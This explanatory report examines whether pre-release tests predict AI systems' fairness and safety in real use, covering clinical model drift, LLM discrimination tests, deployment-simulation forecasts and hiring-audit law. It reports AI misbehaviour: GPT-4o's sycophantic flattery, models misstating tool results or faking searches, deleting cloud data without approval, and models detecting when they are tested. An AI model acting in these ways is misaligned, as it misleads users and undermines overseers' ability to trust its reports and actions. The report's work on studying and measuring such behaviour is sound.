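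The remaining reason is *decline in the better-served group*, which closed much of the pneumonia model's calibration gap. Readers can't distinguish this from a repair if a report gives only the gap, so reports should also give the result for each group. A fairness rule based only on the gap can also do harm. When Davis and colleagues updated the pneumonia model, calibration improved for both sexes but more for men, and the gap was larger than it would have been without the updates. A hospital that rejected any update that widened the gap would have kept worse predictions for both sexes.

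## Do pre-release tests of language models predict their behaviour in use?

Tests built from real conversations can roughly predict how often a language model will misbehave in use, but short bias tests are a poor guide. Language models, which write text in response to instructions (prompts), are harder to test than the systems described so far because one model has many uses. A hospital risk score always receives the same kinds of data about the same kind of person, while a language model may summarize a job application, help with homework and answer a question about depression. Its developer can't list all the uses in advance.

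*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single standard of fairness can cover a general-purpose model, because what counts as fair depends on the use. The researchers want model suppliers to disclose who uses their models and to study how development choices affect fairness later. Companies that build products on a model would then test those products in their own setting.

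Even a model that never changes has no fixed error rate, because the overall rate depends on what people ask:

overall rate = sum over all uses of (share of use × error rate in that use).

A model's overall rate of harmful answers can change when people use it for different things. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 1% of medical conversations and 0.1% of all others. If the medical share of conversations rises from 10% to 30%, the overall rate almost doubles, from 0.19% to 0.37%. The model itself usually changes too. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, in about a year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

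### Passing a discrimination test and still discriminating

In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) designed four experiments in which a standard test is misleading. In the first, a language model summarizes applications for a social worker job, and a hiring manager reads only the summaries. The researchers generated 250 résumés and made four versions of each, identical except for a name and email address typical of White, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants. Five small models then summarized the résumés.

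The researchers first compared the quality of the summaries between groups using ROUGE, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in the model's summary. Each model's scores for the four groups were within 0.02 of each other. Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so a developer could have chosen it and reported that it was fair.

The researchers then had another language model play the hiring manager. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, the interview rate was about 5% higher for White applicants than for Black or Hispanic ones, although the résumés were the same. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap was below 2%. The bias probably came mainly from the summaries, because the manager was much less biased when Llama-2-7B summarized résumés without names and the researchers added the names afterwards.

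One pair of summaries shows how ROUGE can mislead. A third model summarised the same résumé in 1,009 characters for "John Harris" and 733 for "Diego Hernandez". The Hernandez summary was closer to the reference (ROUGE 0.42 against 0.33), but only Harris got an interview. Comparing the summaries' tone, length and mentions of qualities that matter in social work would have pointed to Gemma-2-2B as the fairer model. Still, the result comes only from a simulation, and if the 5% means percentage points, it amounts to about 12 of the 250 résumés.

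Two of the other experiments used red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers. A language model wrote 1,000 hostile questions about a group of people, and the researchers counted how often the tested models gave toxic answers. The last experiment used an image generator that lets users adjust a setting called the guidance scale.

| What varied | Result in one condition | Result in others |
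|---|---|---|
| Which of seven models wrote the questions about women | With Mistral-7B's questions, Llama3-8B can seem the fairest of four models | Across all seven sets, it is the least fair |
| Earlier exchanges in the conversation, from none to five | With none, Gemma-2-9B seems less biased against gay people than Gemma-2-2B | In a longer conversation, it is more biased |
| Guidance scale, from 3 to 13 | At 3, images of women from four ethnic groups get similar scores for sexual content | From 7 upwards, images of Latina women score far higher |

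A developer can look for a test that a favoured model passes by changing which model writes the questions, as well as by choosing among splits of the data. Zollo and colleagues wanted to show that such failures are possible, so we can't tell from their experiments how common they are.

### Do short benchmarks rank models correctly?

A benchmark can be useful without reproducing real use if it ranks models correctly. Even before chatbots became common, researchers doubted whether benchmarks did this. In 2021 Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared two kinds of bias measure across hundreds of trained models. One looked for stereotyped associations in the models' numerical representations of words, and the other looked for biased results in tasks that used those representations. The researchers found no correlation between the two that held across tasks and languages.

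Kristian Lum and colleagues found much the same for newer models in 2024. They took standard short tests of gender stereotypes about occupations and built longer versions from realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories. Results on the short and long versions were not significantly correlated, and the model that looked least biased in the short tests was the least biased in the realistic tasks no more often than expected by chance. But they compared only a few models, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

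*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides the latest evidence on how test scores compare with real use, although it covers harmful content in general and not only bias. OpenAI bases release decisions partly on a set of "challenging prompts", taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The paper tests whether scores on these prompts predicted changes in nine kinds of harmful content across three successive releases. The scores predicted the direction of change correctly in 16 of 27 cases, including seven of the 13 in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

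Three of the six misses concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the prompts in this category, so the test showed no difference between them. But the rate in real use rose from 0.8 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.2 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4.

Pre-release test scores can't be read as rates of unsafe answers in use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of the challenging prompts about sexual content, while 0.11% of all answers in use contained such material. A gap is expected because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty. Some scores also contain labelling errors. GPT-5.5 seemed to do worse than its predecessor on hateful content, but OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

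### Neutral because it cannot judge

A hiring tool that gives every applicant seven out of ten has no gap in scores between groups, but it is useless for choosing between applicants. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) looked for this problem in eight widely used AI platforms by testing their ability as well as their bias.

The first experiment used matched fictitious résumés that signalled different races and genders. It found bias, but the pattern depended on the job and on the combination of race and gender, and some models gave candidates lower scores for any demographic signal. The second experiment gave the platforms résumés that didn't fit the job and résumés with manipulated keywords. Several models that had seemed relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

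Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality" and proposes that auditors always test for both bias and competence. Consistency is a third requirement. Webster cites an earlier audit of two commercial personality-prediction tools whose results changed substantially with irrelevant details such as the file format of a résumé. If a tool is that unstable, a small gap between groups in one test is a poor guide to the gap in the next.

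### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI decided to release the update because users had responded well.

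A larger A/B test would probably not have changed the decision, because the test measured approval and a sycophantic model is good at winning approval. The hiring records that reflected employers' age bias had a similar problem, since more data of the same kind could not reveal the error.

Developers train such models partly by rewarding good answers, and for this update OpenAI also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as rewards. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

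The problem became apparent within days of real use. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates.

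A later release suggests that the new kind of test was useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score on fixed prompts of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a fall of 64%. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The two results are not directly comparable, because one is a score and the other a frequency, and OpenAI called the live figures preliminary. Because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, the test result could have improved without the model's behaviour improving elsewhere, but the live figures make that less likely.

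### Predicted and observed rates

Sheahan (2026) points out in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company brings real use into its pre-release tests. Testers take recent conversations with the current model, remove its last answer, and have the new model write a replacement. Another language model then grades the new answers, and the share of bad ones is the forecast of the new model's rate of bad answers in use. After the release, the same grader checks answers from real conversations.

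Williams and colleagues used this method to forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
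| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across several releases, the median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7 in 100,000. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

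These figures are less impressive than they look, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Anyone could have predicted that GPT-5.4 would make up facts more often than it would produce extremist content. The correlation, calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that every rate would stay as it was with GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5 for both. The simulation did not beat this assumption in the researchers' own statistical test (p = 0.66).

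The simulation was closer than a forecast of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. The first result overstates the simulation's advantage, because a developer can't know in advance which rates will change that much, and a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for those that do. There is better evidence that the simulation predicts the direction of change. It was right about 12 of the 13 large changes in harmful content, compared with seven for the challenging prompts.

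The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use, so that only the simulated environment differed from the real one. Most of the largest errors remained. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less, but GPT-5.4 was a modest step from GPT-5.2, and a model with new abilities might attract quite different requests. The rate of the typical behaviour also varied more within one model's period of use than between one model and the next, possibly because OpenAI kept adjusting its system prompts.

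The forecasts in the table were made partly after the release. The researchers registered their first predictions on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new predictions on 20 April, before they looked at the outcomes. The original predictions did not significantly beat the no-change assumption (p = 0.64) or estimates based on the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). The revised predictions still count as out-of-sample, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

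Later releases have added only a little evidence. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared simulations of the new and old models so that errors common to both would cancel. OpenAI used this method to predict that serious unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, would become more common when its own staff used the model for coding. Monitoring of real work inside the company found an increase of similar size.

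OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks that produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

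According to OpenAI, the method cannot reliably detect failures that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000 messages, a failure at that rate appears once on average and not at all 37% of the time. But if 500 million people each send one message, it will occur about 2,500 times.

Outside auditors generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

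### Forecasts on past and open questions

People also use language models to forecast events, and testers can check whether the stated probabilities are calibrated. The quickest way is to ask about events whose outcomes are already known. But the training data may include an outcome, in which case the model is reproducing the answer instead of predicting it, a problem researchers call leakage.

Leakage can hide poor calibration. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to each of 200 past events. For half of them it draws on outcomes in its training data, and all of those events happened. It has to predict the other half without that information, and 70% of those happened. The tester finds that 85% of the events happened, close to the stated 90%. The training data contains no outcomes for questions that are still open, so events to which the model gives a 90% probability will happen 70% of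 the time.

Testing a model only on events from after its training ended doesn't fully solve the problem. In 2025 Daniel Paleka and colleagues described several other ways answers can leak. A model with a search engine may find later information even if the tester restricts the search to earlier dates. The choice of questions can also give answers away. A tester in 2026 who uses only questions with known answers can include "Will this minister resign before 2030?" only if the minister has already resigned or can no longer do so. Economists can reconstruct the data available to a forecaster in 1985, but removing everything a language model learned about later events is much harder.

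In 2023, Philipp Schoenegger and Peter Park entered GPT-4 in a three-month forecasting tournament with questions whose answers were not yet known. It was significantly less accurate than the median human forecast and not significantly better than answering 50% every time. Schoenegger and Park suggested that GPT-4 had done better in other tests, such as professional exams, partly because it had memorized answers. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is a poor guide to their current ability. But they have also been trained on more text, which is more likely to include the answer to any given past question.

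ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids leakage by using only questions about events whose outcomes are unknown when the model answers. Testers then have to wait for the outcomes, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time they have enough of them.

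## What evidence says more about future reliability?

The best evidence about a system's future reliability comes from outcomes that occur after the period covered by the data used to build it, in the place where people will use it. Before launch, developers can approximate this by testing the system on past data in date order, testing it at other sites, or running it without showing anyone its output. After launch, they can monitor it. Each method can reveal failures that the others miss.

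| Evidence | Data needed | Failures it can reveal | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-ordered test | Several years of dated records with outcomes | Bias that grows as conditions change | Kinds of change that the records don't contain |
| Test at several sites | Records from places that contributed nothing to the system | Dependence on local patients, equipment or habits | Changes over time, and sites unlike those tested |
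| Silent trial | A live data feed, and time for outcomes to arrive | Missing, late or wrongly coded inputs | Effects of people acting on the output |
| Monitoring in use | A continuing record of predictions and outcomes | Changes after launch | Harm before the alarm, and outcomes nobody records |

### Tests before launch

In a time-ordered test, developers fit a system to their earliest records, leave it unchanged, and measure its errors in each later period. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) applied this test to seven types of model that predicted kidney injury or death among patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals. All seven continued to rank patients well, but their calibration worsened, and they increasingly overestimated risk as event rates fell. Among the models predicting death, random forests, neural networks and one form of regression were less sensitive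 than the others to changes in the mix of patients. A held-out test from a single period could not have shown which models would deteriorate less over time. However, a time-ordered test covers only changes that occurred during the period of the records, so a test on records ending in 2019 cannot show how a system would perform during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Testing at several sites shows how much a system depends on its surroundings, but the average across sites can be misleading. Suppose that at ten hospitals the ratio of observed to expected events averages 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 0.86 to 1.14. Even if an eleventh hospital resembles the others, the range that should contain its ratio 95% of the time is wider, at about 0.5 to 1.5. Managers at that hospital need the wider range, but studies often leave it out.

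In a silent trial, the system scores real cases as they arrive, but decision-makers don't see the scores. Davis and colleagues warn that performance can change when a system moves from research files to live records, because the inputs may be coded differently and some arrive later. For example, a research file may list a blood test result under the time when a nurse took the sample, although the result reached the record three hours later, so a model tested on that file is given the result earlier than it would be in live use.

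A silent trial can expose such a fault within days, but measuring bias takes much longer. If 2% of patients have a complication, developers need 50,000 patients to see 100 complications in a group that makes up a tenth of them.

### A monitoring system step by step

Many hospitals that update their models do so on a fixed schedule. In *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, Davis developed a system that updates a model only when its calibration gets worse. This system, which recalibrated the veterans' surgery models in the simulation described earlier, has three parts.

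The first is a calibration curve that changes with every outcome. In a simple version, the curve is

log-odds of the true risk = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk,

with a = 0 and b = 1 for a well-calibrated model. After each outcome, a moves by a small step times the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the curve's current estimate, and b moves in a similar way. With a step of 0.01, a patient with an estimated risk of 10% raises a by 0.009 if the complication occurs and lowers it by 0.001 if it doesn't. If 10 of 100 such patients have the complication, the movements cancel. If 15 do, a rises by about 0.05, and the curve begins to show that the model's predictions are too low. The real system also adjusts the size of the steps as data arrive.

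A drift detector called Adwin then tracks the distance between each prediction and the curve. It keeps a window of recent distances, splits the window into an older and a newer part at many points, and compares the averages. If the newer average is higher by more than chance would plausibly produce, Adwin raises an alarm and drops the older part. Davis and colleagues used a one-sided version that ignores improvements. Adwin has no fixed window length, unlike the rolling-window tests that economists use. The cases left in the window after an alarm are the ones needed to fit an update.

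Finally, a statistical test determines the update. In the surgery study, the options were to keep the model, shift all its log-odds by the same amount, correct their slope as well, or fit a flexible curve. The test selects the simplest option unless a more complex one is clearly more accurate. This caution is justified because, according to Davis and colleagues, retraining a model on recent cases discards what it had learned from older ones, can overfit, and may be no more accurate than recalibration. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* also found that frequent recalibration did better than the other strategies tested.

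The system was highly accurate in tests on simulated data, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020). On the surgery records, it recalibrated the three models 12 times in ten years. Four recalibrations came in 2014, the first year after the data used to fit the models ended, when every model needed at least one. Another four came in 2020, when the pandemic began.

After the updates, however, the readmission model detected a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start, although its calibration and accuracy had recovered. The system also monitors all patients together, and such updates did not reliably close fairness gaps in the surgery models. The test that chooses an update compares the options only with each other, so the best one may still not be good enough. A hospital using a commercial model may be unable to apply any update, because some licences forbid local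 changes. In that case, it can only report the problem or switch the model off.

### Fast detection and false alarms

A more sensitive alarm detects changes sooner but gives more false alarms. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 10% of patients will be readmitted, and a hospital has 1,000 patients a month. The hospital raises an alarm when the observed readmission rate exceeds 10% by more than a chosen number of standard errors. The table shows the average time between false alarms and the average time to detect a rise in the true rate.

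| Rule | False alarm | Rise to 12% detected after | Rise to 16% detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly check, 2 standard errors | Every 4 years | 1.9 months | 1 month |
| Monthly check, 3 standard errors | Every 62 years | 4.9 months | 1 month |
| Quarterly check, 3 standard errors | Every 185 years | 4.1 months | 3 months |

Pooling three months of data helps to detect the small rise but delays detection of the large one. If the model predicts readmission within 30 days, all these times are a month longer, because the hospital has to wait for the outcomes. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, on models for COVID-19 patients, describes the same trade-off in choosing how much recent data to use for updating. Short windows follow changes closely but may contain too few patients. The researchers chose a window of the latest 2,000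 patients.

With a threshold of two standard errors, a single monthly check gives a false alarm about once every four years. A hospital that monitors ten models in five groups each makes 50 checks a month, so it should expect about one false alarm every month. Raising the threshold to three standard errors would reduce this to about one every 15 months, but would make changes in small groups very hard to detect. In a group with 100 patients a month, the rise from 10% to 12% would go unnoticed for about five years on average.

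Hospitals can get earlier warnings by monitoring a model's inputs, because they don't have to wait for outcomes. A new laboratory code or a sudden change in patients' ages would show up at once, although it might not affect the model's accuracy. Davis and colleagues add that the doctors and nurses who use a tool may notice that it is failing before the statistics show it. They also point out that with enough data a detector will flag changes too small to matter for patients, so a hospital should decide beforehand how large a change warrants action.

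### Estimating errors before outcomes are known

A hospital considering a new model has records of its own patients but doesn't yet know how well the model would predict their outcomes. It can estimate this from another hospital's results by giving more weight to patients who resemble its own. However, the other hospital may not know all its patients' outcomes. If the outcome is an abnormal blood test, the hospital knows it only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. This is called the selective labels problem, and it also affects lenders, who see repayments only from people who got a loan.

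Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. At the first hospital, 80% of patients are younger, and doctors order the test for half of the younger patients but only a tenth of the older ones. At the new hospital, 60% of patients are older.

| Method | Estimated error rate at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| Use the tested patients as they are | 11% |
| Correct only for who was tested | 14% |
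| Correct only for the hospitals' different age mix | 15% |
| Correct for both | 22% (the true rate) |

With both corrections, each tested older patient counts 30 times as much as a tested younger one. This removes the bias but makes the estimate imprecise. If the first hospital has 1,000 patients, it has test results for only 20 older patients, and the standard error of the 22% estimate is about 6 percentage points.

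In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) developed a more stable way to make both corrections. They first use the patients with known outcomes to predict how large the model's error will be for each kind of patient, and average these predictions over the new hospital's patients. They then measure how far the predicted errors were from the actual ones for the patients with known outcomes, and add a weighted average of the differences to the first average. Mistakes in the predicted errors and the weights matter mainly when they occur together. If both are off by 10%, the final estimate is off by roughly 1%.

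The researchers tested the method on US intensive care records. The model was trained at one hospital, and the three target hospitals had patients who differed in age, race or ethnicity. The researchers first simulated the outcomes so they would know the right answer. Their estimates were the least biased at all three hospitals. However, a method that made only one of the corrections had a similar total error at two of them, and the results at the third were too uncertain to identify the best method.

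In real blood test results for one heart test, the methods that ignored the difference between hospitals gave much lower error estimates at two of the three hospitals than the methods that accounted for it. This shows that the choice of method affects the estimate, but it doesn't show which estimate was right, because the untested patients' outcomes remain unknown.

The method depends on two assumptions that the available data can't directly test. The first is that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those whose doctors ordered a test are no more likely than the others to have an abnormal result. This is doubtful here, because the model used demographics, admission details and the type of unit, while doctors who order a heart test often know that the patient has chest pain. The second is that patients with the same characteristics have the same risk at both hospitals. Asiaee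 and Aryan's correction for changed disease rates assumes almost the reverse, that patients with the same diagnosis have the same mix of characteristics at both hospitals. A hospital therefore has to judge which assumption is closer to the truth. When Ulichney and Coston broke either of their own assumptions in simulations, every method became increasingly biased.

### When decisions change the data

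Monitoring becomes harder once people act on a system's predictions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of readmission, and a phone call from a nurse halves that risk. The hospital calls everyone with a risk above 15%, so 10 patients return instead of 20. The model now looks inaccurate because it predicted twice as many readmissions as occurred. If the hospital recalibrates it, similar patients will get a risk of 10%, nobody will call them, and 20 of every 100 will return.

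Davis and colleagues warn that updates of this kind can remove useful signals from a model, and they consider the problem unsolved. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a diagnostic tool, notes that using the tool in practice changes both the mix of patients and the relationship between the predictors and the outcome. These changes can make the tool less accurate.

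Systems that reject people cause a different problem, because their mistakes can go unnoticed. If a lender's model wrongly rejects people from one neighbourhood, the lender will never see them repay, and a model retrained on the lender's records may continue to reject them. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would reject and see how many repay. A hospital would find it harder to justify withholding help from patients at random, so the silent trial may be its last chance to collect outcomes that the model hasn't influenced.

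### What the law requires

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of each race and sex group that the tool selects, or that scores above the median, then divides it by the highest group's share to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city law sets no minimum. It also doesn't require auditors to check whether the tool picks people who do the job well.

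*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of these audits from 44 published reports. Three quarters of the reports used data from real hiring, but auditors may pool data from several employers, so the audit on an employer's website may include none of that employer's applicants. Another 16% used test data. In some of those reports, the scores came from a random-number generator, so the audits provide no evidence about how the tool behaves now or will behave later.

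Most audits also lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. If these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% of the impact ratios would be below 0.8. The figure could be 70% if they all belonged to whichever group was being compared, though the researchers accept that this is unlikely.

Yearly audits could at least show whether a tool's disparities are changing. But Gerchick and colleagues found only 13 follow-ups in 2024 to the 25 reports from 2023. Some follow-ups seemed to cover the same period as the earlier report. Without version numbers, it was also hard to know whether the tool had changed.

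For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers searched the websites of 267 employers with open jobs in New York City and found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the city's AI hiring law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether their tools fall under it. The state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

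The text of the European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to examine their training and test data for possible biases and take steps to detect, prevent and correct them. Providers must also follow a written plan for monitoring their systems after sale. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the main duties, including the examination for bias. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product safety laws. The monitoring article is outside the postponed chapter, but the rules that define a high-risk system are in it, so the article will probably have little effect before those dates. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

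The rules largely exempt older systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, they will cover it only after its design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company's unchanged model could therefore grow more biased as the population changes and still stay outside the rules.

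A 2026 change in European Union rules makes monitoring easier by letting companies that use high-risk AI systems, and those that build or use other AI systems, process sensitive data such as race to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if it is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. The EU specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. But companies must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, which could make it harder to check whether the bias has returned.

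### Why pre-deployment checks are still worth doing

Checks before deployment can't replace later evidence, but they take less time and prevent some harm altogether. The Stanford audit of two mortality models took 115 person-hours, while a silent trial can take months, and monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use. Faults are also easier to fix before launch. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue for continuous auditing but accept that earlier tests can find certain kinds of failure. They note that developers correcting a system already in use may not have time to retrain it.

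Even a small test will usually detect a large fault. In the earlier example, a test with only 50 people from the second group would usually miss a five-point gap. But if that group's error rate were 40% instead of 15%, for example because the system misread one of its inputs, the same test would detect the gap 99% of the time.

Bias check results also provide a baseline for monitoring. If a hospital finds a six-point gap between patient groups in a model's third year, it needs to know how large the gap was at launch. If the gap is new, staff can look for changes in patients, equipment or record-keeping, but if it was there from the start, the fault probably lies in the model or the data used to build it. A baseline is most useful with a confidence interval, or with an equivalence test that puts an upper bound on the original gap.
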